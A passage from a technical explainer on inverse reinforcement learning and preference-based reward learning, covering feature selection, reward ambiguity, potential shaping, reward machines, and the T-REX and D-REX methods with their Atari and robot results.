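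One formulation of inverse reinforcement learning is a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner chooses a policy, and the opponent chooses feature weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The learner's payoff is its own reward minus the demonstrator's. The learner can always secure a payoff of at least zero, because for any weights there is a policy at least as good as the demonstrator's, and by the minimax theorem it doesn't matter who chooses first. A policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature earns more reward than the demonstrator whatever the weights are.

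When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the demonstrator's total then makes one of the two worse, and the opponent can put all the weight on that one. If every feature is paired with its negative, the learner's safest choice is to match the demonstrator's totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

They tested this with a driver who went slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, averaging 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both rates. The new method was given features whose signs marked speed as good and collisions and driving on the grass as bad, and its policy drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. But it got the same results without a demonstration, so the signs alone were enough to produce them. The policy is an improvement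 only if the signs are right. If the driver really wanted to hit cars, the learner did worse by his standards. Learnfun similarly assumes a positive sign for every byte, but without anyone's knowledge to support that choice.

### Too many candidate features

The taxi model's 22 features were all things a driver might care about, unlike most bytes of a game's memory. Extra features can require more demonstrations, even when the method can in principle ignore them. In one of Abbeel and Ng's tests, about one in ten of a grid's 64 regions carried a reward, and their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which regions those were.

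In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) found a more serious effect in a highway simulation with many irrelevant features. Their "lawful" demonstrator drove at an average speed of 2.41, on a scale where 1 is slow. A policy learned by Abbeel and Ng's method averaged 1.05, the same as a random baseline. The paper's own method, which selects features, averaged 2.31.

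A common remedy is a sparsity penalty, which charges the program for every weight it uses. The program maximizes

log-probability of the demonstrations − λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)

where λ sets the price. A weight leaves zero only if its entry in the gradient is larger than λ in size. With λ = 5, the score and the sound counter in the example would still get in, while a byte whose totals differed by 2 through chance would stay out. Ziebart and colleagues note that this kind of penalty follows from allowing for sampling error in the demonstrated totals, with a higher price for features whose totals are less certain.

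Under a sparsity penalty, a variable enters the reward if the demonstrator's total differs enough from the comparison. The penalty doesn't break the tie between the score and the sound counter, because it is 0.4λ however the program divides a weight of 0.4 between them. A rule that penalized the number of nonzero weights would keep only one of the two, but not necessarily the score.

### Building and selecting features

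Levine and colleagues build new features from a large collection of simple ones, rather than only selecting among them. Their method alternates between finding a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is best and fitting a decision tree that reproduces this reward from the simple features. The tree includes a simple feature if splitting on it helps reproduce the reward. The new features are combinations such as "fast and near a police car", which a weighted sum of speed and police presence cannot express.

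In the highway task, the combination of speed and lane matters. The researchers also tried a rival method that adds features step by step, starting it with only a speed feature that they knew to be relevant. Its policy matched the lawful demonstrator's average speed exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the demonstrator avoided doing. Different behavior can produce the same average over a whole drive, so a match between averages is only as informative as the features being averaged.

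Later methods still build features but use different criteria for including them. Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learn how relevant each feature is while balancing a simple reward against a close fit. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also combine simple features with "and", but assign prior probabilities to the possible combinations and update them using the demonstrations. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct features for which no small change to the demonstrator's policy would increase the reward, rather than choosing among recorded variables. They then pick the reward that most penalizes departures from that policy.

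Baimukashev and colleagues select features before running any other policy. The candidates are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products. They estimate how typical each demonstrated episode is of the whole set, and keep the features whose totals over an episode best predict that estimate. They base this on the maximum-entropy formula, in which episodes with more reward are more probable. They then use the gradient to set the weights.

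In CartPole, the selected features produced policies that scored 455 out of 500, compared with 115 for all the candidate features and 93 for features picked by hand. In the other two tasks, selection produced a reward with fewer features that did about as well as one using all the candidates.

This test for entry can mislead because an episode may be typical only because the environment makes it likely, not because the demonstrator wanted it. If every demonstration lasts 100 steps, the clock's total never varies, so it can't predict anything and drops out. If the lengths differ, the clock may enter again, because the method calculates an episode's log-probability by adding a term for every step. The clock also rises at every step, so the two totals can move together whatever the demonstrator cares about. The test would also rank the score and the sound counter identically.

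*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on simulated walking and running robots, adds episodes from a briefly trained policy to the selection step and labels them as improbable. A feature can now be selected because it separates good episodes from poor ones, though if the poor ones end early, the difference in length alone could produce that separation. The rewards have between 10 and 20 weights, few enough for a person to read. On a simulated two-legged walker, a policy trained on such a reward scored 3,108, compared with 4,242 for the demonstrator.

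Researchers can also use simplicity to choose a reward without a list of candidates. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and then goes home. Among the rewards that explain the policy, they look for the one that changes least often, or the one they can build from the fewest features when the features are unknown. In a grid of 25 cells, looking for the fewest changes found all five changes when they had the exact policy. With 200,000 recorded episodes, this method found about one change, and it needed 8 million to find all five reliably. Looking for the fewest features recovered features for the home and water cells, but many sets of features describe the same reward equally well, so the researchers had to align their features with the true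 ones before comparing them.

### Neural and adversarial rewards

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the reward directly from the state, so nobody has to list features. Training still compares the demonstrator with the current policy, but now it compares how often they visit each state. It raises the reward of states the demonstrator visits more often and lowers the reward of states the policy visits more often. Any pattern in the input that distinguishes these two groups of states can become part of the reward.

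Adversarial methods make this explicit by training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. The learner is trained to produce behavior that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's, and the two train in turn. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, describe a well-known example, GAIL, as matching how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each combination of state and action. The idea is close to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the second step of that algorithm as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and notes that Abbeel and Ng call this classifier a reward function.

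Whether a variable enters the inferred reward depends on how well it distinguishes the learner from the demonstrator. If the learner's early policies die at step 60, any state with the clock at 80 must come from the demonstrator, so the clock separates the two very well. A recording difference unrelated to the goal can be just as effective. If the demonstrator played with the sound on and the learner trains with it off, the sound counter identifies the demonstrator after a single point.

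More flexible rewards also need more data. In the robot experiments, Baimukashev and colleagues compared their short rewards with adversarial ones that had 609 parameters. On the two-legged walker, the better of two adversarial methods scored 1,856, while the short reward scored 3,108. On a running robot the gap was small, at 5,264 against 5,514. They attribute the short rewards' advantage to needing less data, so the ranking might change with more demonstrations.

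### Inferring stages from raw states

Each of these rewards depends only on the current recorded state. Suppose a warehouse robot has to visit a pickup point and then a drop-off point, repeatedly, and the recorded state is only its position. A reward for being at the drop-off point would also reward the robot for staying there. A reward machine solves this with a small set of nodes that track which stage of the task the robot is in. Each position has a label, such as "pickup", and the label can move the machine to another node, where different positions earn rewards.

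Earlier methods for learning reward machines needed someone to supply the labels. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the labels and the machine together from sequences of states and the demonstrator's behavior after them, in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have left the machine in different nodes. A solver searches for all the labels and machines consistent with every such pair of histories.

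The machine therefore separates two states if doing so helps to explain a later change in behavior. Learnfun's orderings register a new stage when a byte such as the world number goes up, but the machine doesn't need any variable to rise. If the state included a clock that the demonstrator ignored, states differing only in the clock could share a label.

On a grid of 16 cells, the method recovered the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone to avoid, using histories of up to nine steps. It returned 12 solutions, which differed only in how nodes and labels were named. In a second task, where the robot patrolled four rooms in order, histories of up to nine steps gave about 414 million pairs. These took up nearly 25 gigabytes, so Shehab and colleagues added a procedure to query the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. In about 97% of trials, the better setting of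 this procedure used under 300,000 pairs to narrow 1,152 candidates to the correct 36, which again differed only in naming.

These results require the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after each history, up to the chosen length, which a real program would have to estimate from recordings. The method also needs a finite list of states, and adding a 100-step clock to a 16-cell grid would turn 16 states into as many as 1,600. The inferred machine only separates the stages, so a further round of inverse reinforcement learning has to find the rewards within each stage.

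## What demonstrations cannot settle about the reward

Even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect model of the environment, many rewards can explain the same behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this set always includes a reward of zero everywhere.

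When the reward depends only on the state, a short condition describes the whole set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. Oh derives it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* from the value of each state, which is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from that state on, with γ again reducing the weight of later steps. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's action is best if the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A constant reward meets this condition everywhere because it makes all states equally valuable.

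Among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell pick the one under which the demonstrator's behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out constant rewards, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the programmer and isn't evidence about the demonstrator. In a simple example from Shehab and colleagues, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

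### Adding a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a large family of changes to the reward that never change the best policy. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and set

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms come to

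[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy starting from the same state gains or loses this amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

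Any state variable can serve as the potential. With γ = 1, the added reward at each step is the change in the variable, so the total is its final value minus its initial value. In the four snapshots, position goes from 2 to 7, 1 and then 5. The rewards are +5, −6 and +4, which add up to 3, the same as 5 − 2. If a program rewarded the rises and ignored the fall, the total would be 9, and a player could collect more by going back and forth.

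*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because the program rewarded it for getting closer to a goal but did not penalize it for moving away. If the reward for each move is instead the change in a potential function, and γ = 1, the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

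The condition on final states matters for clocks because rewarding each tick also rewards survival when death can end the game early. To cancel this effect, the program would have to subtract the total clock reward when the game ends.

### Rising value without rising reward

Suppose a player walks down a corridor and earns one point only on reaching the exit. With γ = 0.9, the value of standing one step from the exit is 1, and each additional step away multiplies it by 0.9. Using this value as the potential to shape the reward gives a second reward that fits the same behavior.

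| Steps from the exit | Value | New reward for moving closer | New reward for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The value rises at every step of the walk, although the original reward stays at zero until the last step. The same is true of any deterministic task that gives a reward only at the end. Along the best path, each state's value is γ times the next state's, so the value rises with each step. In a task with randomness, the value rises on average, but an unlucky step can lower it.

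A variable that rises throughout a good demonstration may therefore be tracking value, as the player's position does in the corridor. Learnfun's rule picks out such variables, and choosing moves that increase value is a sensible way to play. But value depends on both the goal and the map, so it must be recalculated if the exit moves, whereas the reward for reaching the exit stays the same.

Treating value as the reward also changes the behavior. If the player received the value of the current state as a reward at every step, standing next to the exit forever would give a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Leaving would end the rewards, so the best policy would be to stay there.

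### What an ideal demonstrator reveals

Potentials account for only part of the ambiguity about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly how much ambiguity remains with several kinds of data. It assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and people who act exactly as the learning program models them. Rewards may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

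| What the program observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The policy of a demonstrator who uses every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Potentials, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Choices between whole recordings, with the same pattern of mistakes | Potentials that are equal at all starting states, and rewards for steps no recording can reach |
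| Choices between fragments of any length, with the same pattern of mistakes | Rewards for impossible steps |

The first result rules out the zero reward unless the demonstrator uses every action in every state, because a zero reward makes every action optimal. In practice, a demonstrator who always makes the same choice may be ignoring other actions that are just as good, in which case the reward could still be zero. The result also assumes that the program has the demonstrator's policy for every state. If it has only recordings of optimal play, rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as they don't make those states worth visiting.

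A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a demonstrator who always takes the best action shows which action that is, but not how much worse the others are. The frequency of mistakes shows this if it follows a known formula. Similarly, comparisons from a judge who never errs leave more about the reward undetermined than comparisons from one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last row of the table is an ideal that real data won't reach, since it requires the exact probability of every choice, including choices between single steps.

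Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the demonstrator who makes mistakes. They assume that the program knows the environment, γ and the policy π, which gives every action some probability. They also assume that the demonstrator balances reward against randomness, and that the program knows the weight λ on randomness. Then for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

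reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, the values of v. We could set v equal to any state variable, even a clock or a music counter, and still find a reward that explains everything the demonstrator did.

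### Watching in two environments

Value combines immediate reward with later reward, and observing the same goal under different conditions can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that policies from two environments, or from two demonstrators with different values of γ, can determine the reward up to an added constant. Both demonstrators must have the same reward, and the conditions must differ enough that only a constant change in value could explain both policies. If the conditions differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

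A deadline can also make it possible to identify the reward from a single environment. On the last step the demonstrator has no further choices to prepare for, so the action depends only on the immediate reward and any terminal reward. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can be enough when the immediate reward doesn't change over time and the program knows the terminal reward. For example, suppose actions have predictable results and the demonstrator can stay put at the start and reach every state within d moves. Then the policy over d + 1 steps determines the immediate reward up to a constant.

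A clock that ticks once at every step, forever, adds the same constant to every reward, so neither method can find the clock's weight, and the weight doesn't affect behavior. If the clock stops when the player dies, it no longer adds a constant, and its weight can show up in how much risk the player takes.

A program can still choose one reward by convention without a second environment or a deadline. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This gives the program a single reward to estimate, but the demonstrator's own reward may be another one that fits.

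### Variables that always move together

A reward made from a list of features has another source of ambiguity. Suppose that in every recorded step the score rises by s and a by-product rises by b = c × s, where c never changes. Now take cδ away from the score's weight and add δ to the by-product's weight:

(w₁ − cδ)s + (w₂ + δ)b = w₁s + w₂b + δ(b − cs)

The last term is zero in all the data, so changing δ affects neither the reward of any recorded step nor any measure of fit based on those rewards. On a new step the two rewards differ by δ(b − cs), which is zero as long as the by-product and the score keep the ratio c that they have in the data.

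Inverse reinforcement learning also uses data from the comparison policies' runs. If one of these policies sets off the scoring sound without scoring, the sound counter's entry in the gradient changes, and the program can correct the counter's weight. A program that learns only from a fixed set of recordings has no such opportunity.

A constant gap between two rewards has a similar effect. In the four snapshots, score and enemy health always add up to 5, so a reward for score is 5 higher per snapshot than a reward for low enemy health. Both rewards gave the same probability when we compared two halves of equal length because the gap added the same amount to each half. With halves of unequal length, the probabilities would differ because the gap would add more to the longer half.

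*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) proves the same result for robots that copy a person's actions without learning a reward. In its example, a person teaches a robot to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl. More demonstrations with the bowl in the same place cannot help, because they all satisfy the same equation.

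### How a penalty divides the weight

Programs often choose among equally good fits by penalizing large weights. Suppose a counter ticks ten times for every point, and the program needs to give each point a total reward of 1. The weights must then satisfy

w₁ + 10w₂ = 1

A common choice is to minimize w₁² + w₂², which gives w₁ = 1/101 for the score and w₂ = 10/101 for the counter. Each point brings ten ticks, so the counter, a by-product, contributes 100/101 of the reward and the score contributes 1/101, even though the score fits the data equally well.

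Rewarding the counter more than the score makes no difference while the two move together. But if the learner finds a way to make the counter tick without scoring, it earns 0.99 for ten ticks, and if the counter is switched off, it earns only 0.01 for a real point.

The sparsity penalty from the previous section goes further. Putting everything on the score costs 1, and putting everything on the counter costs 0.1, so the program drops the score altogether. The outcome depends only on how fast the counter ticks:

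| Ticks per point | By-product's share, squared penalty | By-product's share, sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/101 | None |
| 1 | 1/2 | Any share costs the same |
| 10 | 100/101 | All |

The problem remains without the penalty. If both weights start at zero and the program follows the gradient, each update moves the counter's weight ten times as far as the score's, which leads to the same 100-to-1 division. Rescaling the variables to have equal spread makes the shares equal, but that division is also arbitrary. If nine by-products each move one for one with the score, the squared penalty leaves the score a tenth of the reward.

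### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Real demonstrators also fall short in ways that no simple formula describes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask only for an upper limit on how far each one falls short. For a given reward, a demonstrator's shortfall is the best achievable total minus the demonstrator's own. The program keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits:

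shortfall of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ, for every k

The rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs so that the limits are comparable. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of remaining rewards cannot grow. It shrinks if at least one of those rewards would put the new demonstrator over the limit.

Kim and colleagues prove that truly optimal behavior is also nearly optimal under every remaining reward in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small limit. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough that each badly wrong reward puts at least one of them over the limit. Both results assume that the limits are correct. If a limit is too strict, the program may throw away the true reward.

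They also show that learning from rankings can fail even when every ranking is right. In their example, each demonstrator chooses among three actions, and only action 1 has any value. One demonstrator always takes action 1. Two mediocre ones nearly always take action 2 and occasionally action 1. A bad one always takes action 3. The rankings given to the program place each of the first three demonstrators above the bad one, but don't compare those three with each other.

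If the mediocre demonstrators take action 1 one time in a hundred, putting all the reward on action 1 gives the three rankings probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.73, with a product of 0.18. Putting it all on action 2 gives 0.73, 0.73 and 0.50, with a product of 0.27. The ranking method therefore selects action 2, which two of the three rankings support. The feasible-set method avoids this mistake because the first demonstrator's limit of zero means that action 1 must be best.

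This limit comes from information that the ranking method did not receive. Adding one comparison between the good demonstrator and a mediocre one would put action 1 ahead. The example shows that correct rankings are not always enough, but it does not show how often real sets of rankings lack a comparison they need.

Maximum-entropy methods have a related weakness, since enough bad demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 cells with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far truly optimal behavior fell short under the learned reward. Increasing the number of demonstrators from 1 to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method. However, the feasible-set method needed a limit for each demonstrator, which someone would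 have to guess for real demonstrators.

The feasible set still contains the constant reward, which gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that most favors the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Someone who only wants a program to do the task may not need to know the true reward. Any reward that fits the data will do if all such rewards have the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues show that this is true for most of the data sources they studied, provided the learner finds a best policy and uses it in the same environment. Comparisons by a judge who never errs are an exception. They show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, and the size of the difference can matter when an action's outcome is uncertain.

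A reward can make the demonstrator's policy one of the best without having the same set of best policies as the demonstrator's own reward. The zero reward, for example, makes all policies equally good, so a learner trained on it may do anything. Even when two rewards have the same best policy, their second-best policies can differ, so a learner whose training falls short of the best may behave well under one reward and badly under the other.

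When the environment changes, the argument about potentials holds only if the program stores the new reward by state and next state. In the corridor, suppose the program instead stores it by state and action, with 0 for pressing the button that moves the player closer to the exit and less than 0 for anything else. If someone swaps the controls, the learner keeps pressing the old button and walks away from the exit. Storing the reward by state and next state would avoid this, because the reward for getting closer would still be 0.

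Even rewards that depend on the next state can fail, because the data do not determine all of their values. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fitted perfectly before can give an action any average reward if the action's possible outcomes or their probabilities change. This applies to demonstrations and to every other data source that does not determine how reward is divided among an action's outcomes.

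These results describe the worst case, and a sensible preference among rewards can do much better. Shehab and colleagues used their fewest-features search to learn a reward in an open grid, then tested it in grids with added barriers or sticky cells. They scored each resulting policy by how well it predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward, where higher is better. With barriers, the learned reward scored −1.252 and the true reward −1.250, while reusing the policy from the open grid scored −1.285. A standard maximum-entropy reward scored lower still, at −1.324, but unlike the true reward, it could not change over time. The fewest-features search suited this test because the researchers had built the true reward from only two features.

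## Learning a reward from ranked behavior

Someone who plays a game badly can often still tell which of two players is better. Preference learning uses judgments like this to learn a reward, so it needs neither a simulator nor an expert demonstrator. It can also be used to try to exceed the demonstrator's scores, because a ranking from bad to mediocre play may indicate what good play would look like. But the method also counts anything else that increases from bad to mediocre play as improvement.

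### What one comparison does to the weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and F(A) and F(B) are the feature totals of two recordings. The Bradley-Terry model then depends only on the difference between them:

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (F(B) − F(A))))

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe fitting this model as logistic regression on feature differences. If the judge preferred B, the program makes that choice more probable by following the slope of log P:

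change in wₖ = step size × (1 − P) × (Fₖ(B) − Fₖ(A))

The factor 1 − P is close to zero when the program already assigned a high probability to the judge's choice, and larger otherwise. It is the same for every feature, so each weight changes in proportion to how much higher its feature is in the better recording.

Here is one update for the four snapshots, with the second half preferred, all weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.1.

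| Variable | First half | Second half | Difference | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 4 | +2 | 0.10 |
| Position | 9 | 6 | −3 | −0.15 |
| Score | 1 | 4 | +3 | 0.15 |
| Clock | 21 | 25 | +4 | 0.20 |
| Enemy health | 9 | 6 | −3 | −0.15 |

The clock gains the most weight because it differs the most. Position gets a negative weight because it drops at the start of the new level. The formula doesn't account for why a feature is higher, so a goal, a means and a by-product all gain weight in the same way.

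After this step, the program gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.91, and the next update is less than a fifth as large. Inverse reinforcement learning keeps adjusting each weight until the feature totals match, but here all the updates shrink together once the program can predict the ranking, whichever features it uses to do so.

A comparison lowers the clock's weight only if the clock is lower in the better recording. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that about seven comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the wrong rewards if the comparisons cut the set of possible rewards at random. Comparisons are far from random when the score and a chime counter always change by the same amount from one recording to the other, and such comparisons never distinguish the score from the counter.

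A learned reward can end up partly measuring how long a recording is. If the reward includes a constant amount per step, learning increases that constant whenever the better-ranked recordings are also longer. When the recordings are equally long, the constant adds the same total to each and cancels out of the comparison.

### How T-REX learns from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that applies this model to the images on a game's screen, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 recordings of a program playing at different points in its training and ranked them by their true scores, which gave 66 comparisons. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to four successive frames at a time, so that higher-ranked recordings would have larger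 total rewards.

Sixty-six comparisons are very few for training a neural network, so T-REX cuts the recordings into short clips. For most games it used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and ranked the clips in each pair in the same order as the recordings they came from. Some of these rankings are wrong, since a good player may play badly for a few seconds. In Enduro, a racing game, training on clips produced policies that scored zero, so the researchers used thinned-out versions of the full recordings instead.

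The two clips in a pair are equally long, and the clip from the better recording must start at least as far into its game as the other clip does. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than picking clips at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one, and that it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

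The first reason makes sense in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A weak player's fifth minute may show more missing bricks than a strong player's first, so comparing the two would teach the network that missing bricks are bad.

The researchers also covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't just learn to read them. In some games they hid more, including the count of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. This makes the test harder, but it also means someone had already decided which parts of the display would reveal the goal. With the score hidden, the network has to build its reward from things that accompany scoring, such as missing bricks.

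### Why the start rule favors a clock

The start rule has a side effect that follows from the gradient. Suppose something on the screen shows the time, and the clock reads t at step t. Let the worse clip start at step a, the better one at step b, and let both last L steps. The clock's totals then differ by

(b + (b + 1) + … + (b + L − 1)) − (a + (a + 1) + … + (a + L − 1)) = L(b − a)

The rule requires b to be at least a, so this difference is never negative. Every pair either raises the clock's weight or leaves it unchanged.

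For example, suppose each clip lasts 50 steps and can start anywhere in the first 1,000 steps of its recording. If the program picks a random start for the worse clip, then a random start for the better clip from the steps that remain, the better clip starts about 250 steps later on average. Its clock total is therefore about 12,500 higher. If the program picked both starts independently, the average difference would be zero. Independent starts would still favor a clock if the better recordings lasted longer, because only those recordings would contain the latest times.

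The rule also favors missing bricks, because they too accumulate during a game. It helps the network detect progress but doesn't help it distinguish progress from the passing of time. How much this matters depends on whether the screen shows the time and whether another feature predicts the ranking better. Adding a clock to a game whose true reward is known would test this directly.

T-REX can also reward survival without a clock on the screen. Before training a policy, the researchers passed the network's output through a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every additional step therefore earns a positive reward, even if the network gave it a very low score. Because the clips in each pair are equally long, the rankings could not determine how large this constant reward should be.

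### What the trained policies achieved

Policies trained on the learned rewards outscored the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table also includes results for rankings made by people, which are described later.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
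| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

These figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because each is the average score of the best of three training runs. They still show that learning from a ranking can be far more useful than imitation. A method that copied the demonstrator did worse than the average demonstration in every game.

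The learned reward tracked the true score well in five games, including on recordings that scored much higher than any demonstration. The results in the other three games are harder to interpret. In Hero, where the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people, the policy scored nothing. Brown and colleagues blame the game's complexity and a reward that did not extend well beyond the demonstrations. Given recordings of human novices, T-REX also failed to beat the best novice in two other maze games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, but it succeeded in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball.

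Pong counts as a success, since losing by 2 points is better than losing by 6. But the learned reward was higher for long, close games. All the demonstrators lost on average, and better players usually lose more slowly, so length was probably a good guide to skill in the recordings, though it stops being one once a player can win.

In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of new recordings poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It repeatedly earned points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program inferred the demonstrators' goal.

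*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested the survival problem more directly. It used the same 12 recordings, but produced many rewards that fit the ranking instead of one. In Beam Rider, the average of these rewards put four partly trained policies in the right order, with predicted totals from 17 to 58. The better policies also played for longer. A policy that never pressed anything survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game. Its predicted total was 103, higher than any of the four, but its true score was zero.

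The same study trained policies on its average reward for Beam Rider, and they scored about 5,500, four times the best demonstration, so a reward can have a serious loophole that the trained policies happen not to exploit. Some of the rewards that fit the ranking gave the idle policy an extremely low total, so their disagreement was a warning sign. In Breakout, a policy that never released the ball also had a high predicted total at first. Adding a recording of this policy, ranked worst, and one of a strong policy, ranked best, cut that total from 41 to −5.

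### Rankings from training order and from people

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX without a judge, ranking recordings in the order a learning program produced them. This assumes that the program improves with practice. They tested it on three simulated robots meant to move forward as fast as possible, using recordings from earlier or later stages of training.

With rankings by time, the robots traveled farther than the best demonstration in seven of eight settings, the same number as with true rankings. A running robot whose best demonstration covered 12.5 units reached 51.4 with rankings by time and 46.9 with true ones. In the setting where both failed, a four-legged robot covered 1.3 units with rankings by time and 7.3 with true ones, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

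Ranking recordings by training time applies learnfun's assumption that later is better to whole recordings instead of moments within a game. A clock that restarts with each recording gains no weight from this ranking if all the recordings are equally long, as they were here. But any habit that changes with practice does gain weight, whether or not it helps. Some robot progress models apply the same assumption to the frames of a single recording, which makes it harder to separate a clock from progress.

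Rankings can also contain mistakes. The researchers swapped neighboring recordings in the ranking for a one-legged hopping robot, and found that T-REX performed well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. For the Atari games, they showed pairs of recordings to paid online workers, collected six judgments per pair and used the most common answer. The workers were correct about 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

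Label accuracy alone doesn't explain why the policies did well in some games and poorly in others. Enduro had the least accurate labels, and its policy scored almost nothing. Beam Rider's labels were only slightly more accurate, but its policy did as well as one trained using the true ranking.

The gradient suggests why random mistakes do limited harm. If each label is wrong with probability e, the first update is on average 1 − 2e times as large as it would be with perfect labels. At 15% errors, the average update for every feature shrinks to 70% of its size, so the updates for the score and a by-product stay in the same proportion. These tests therefore show how T-REX handles random errors, but not what happens when careful judges keep choosing recordings that share a by-product.

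### Rankings made by adding noise

Three of the four T-REX researchers later removed the need for a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, call their method D-REX. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At a level of 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
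3. Rank every recording with less noise above every recording with more.
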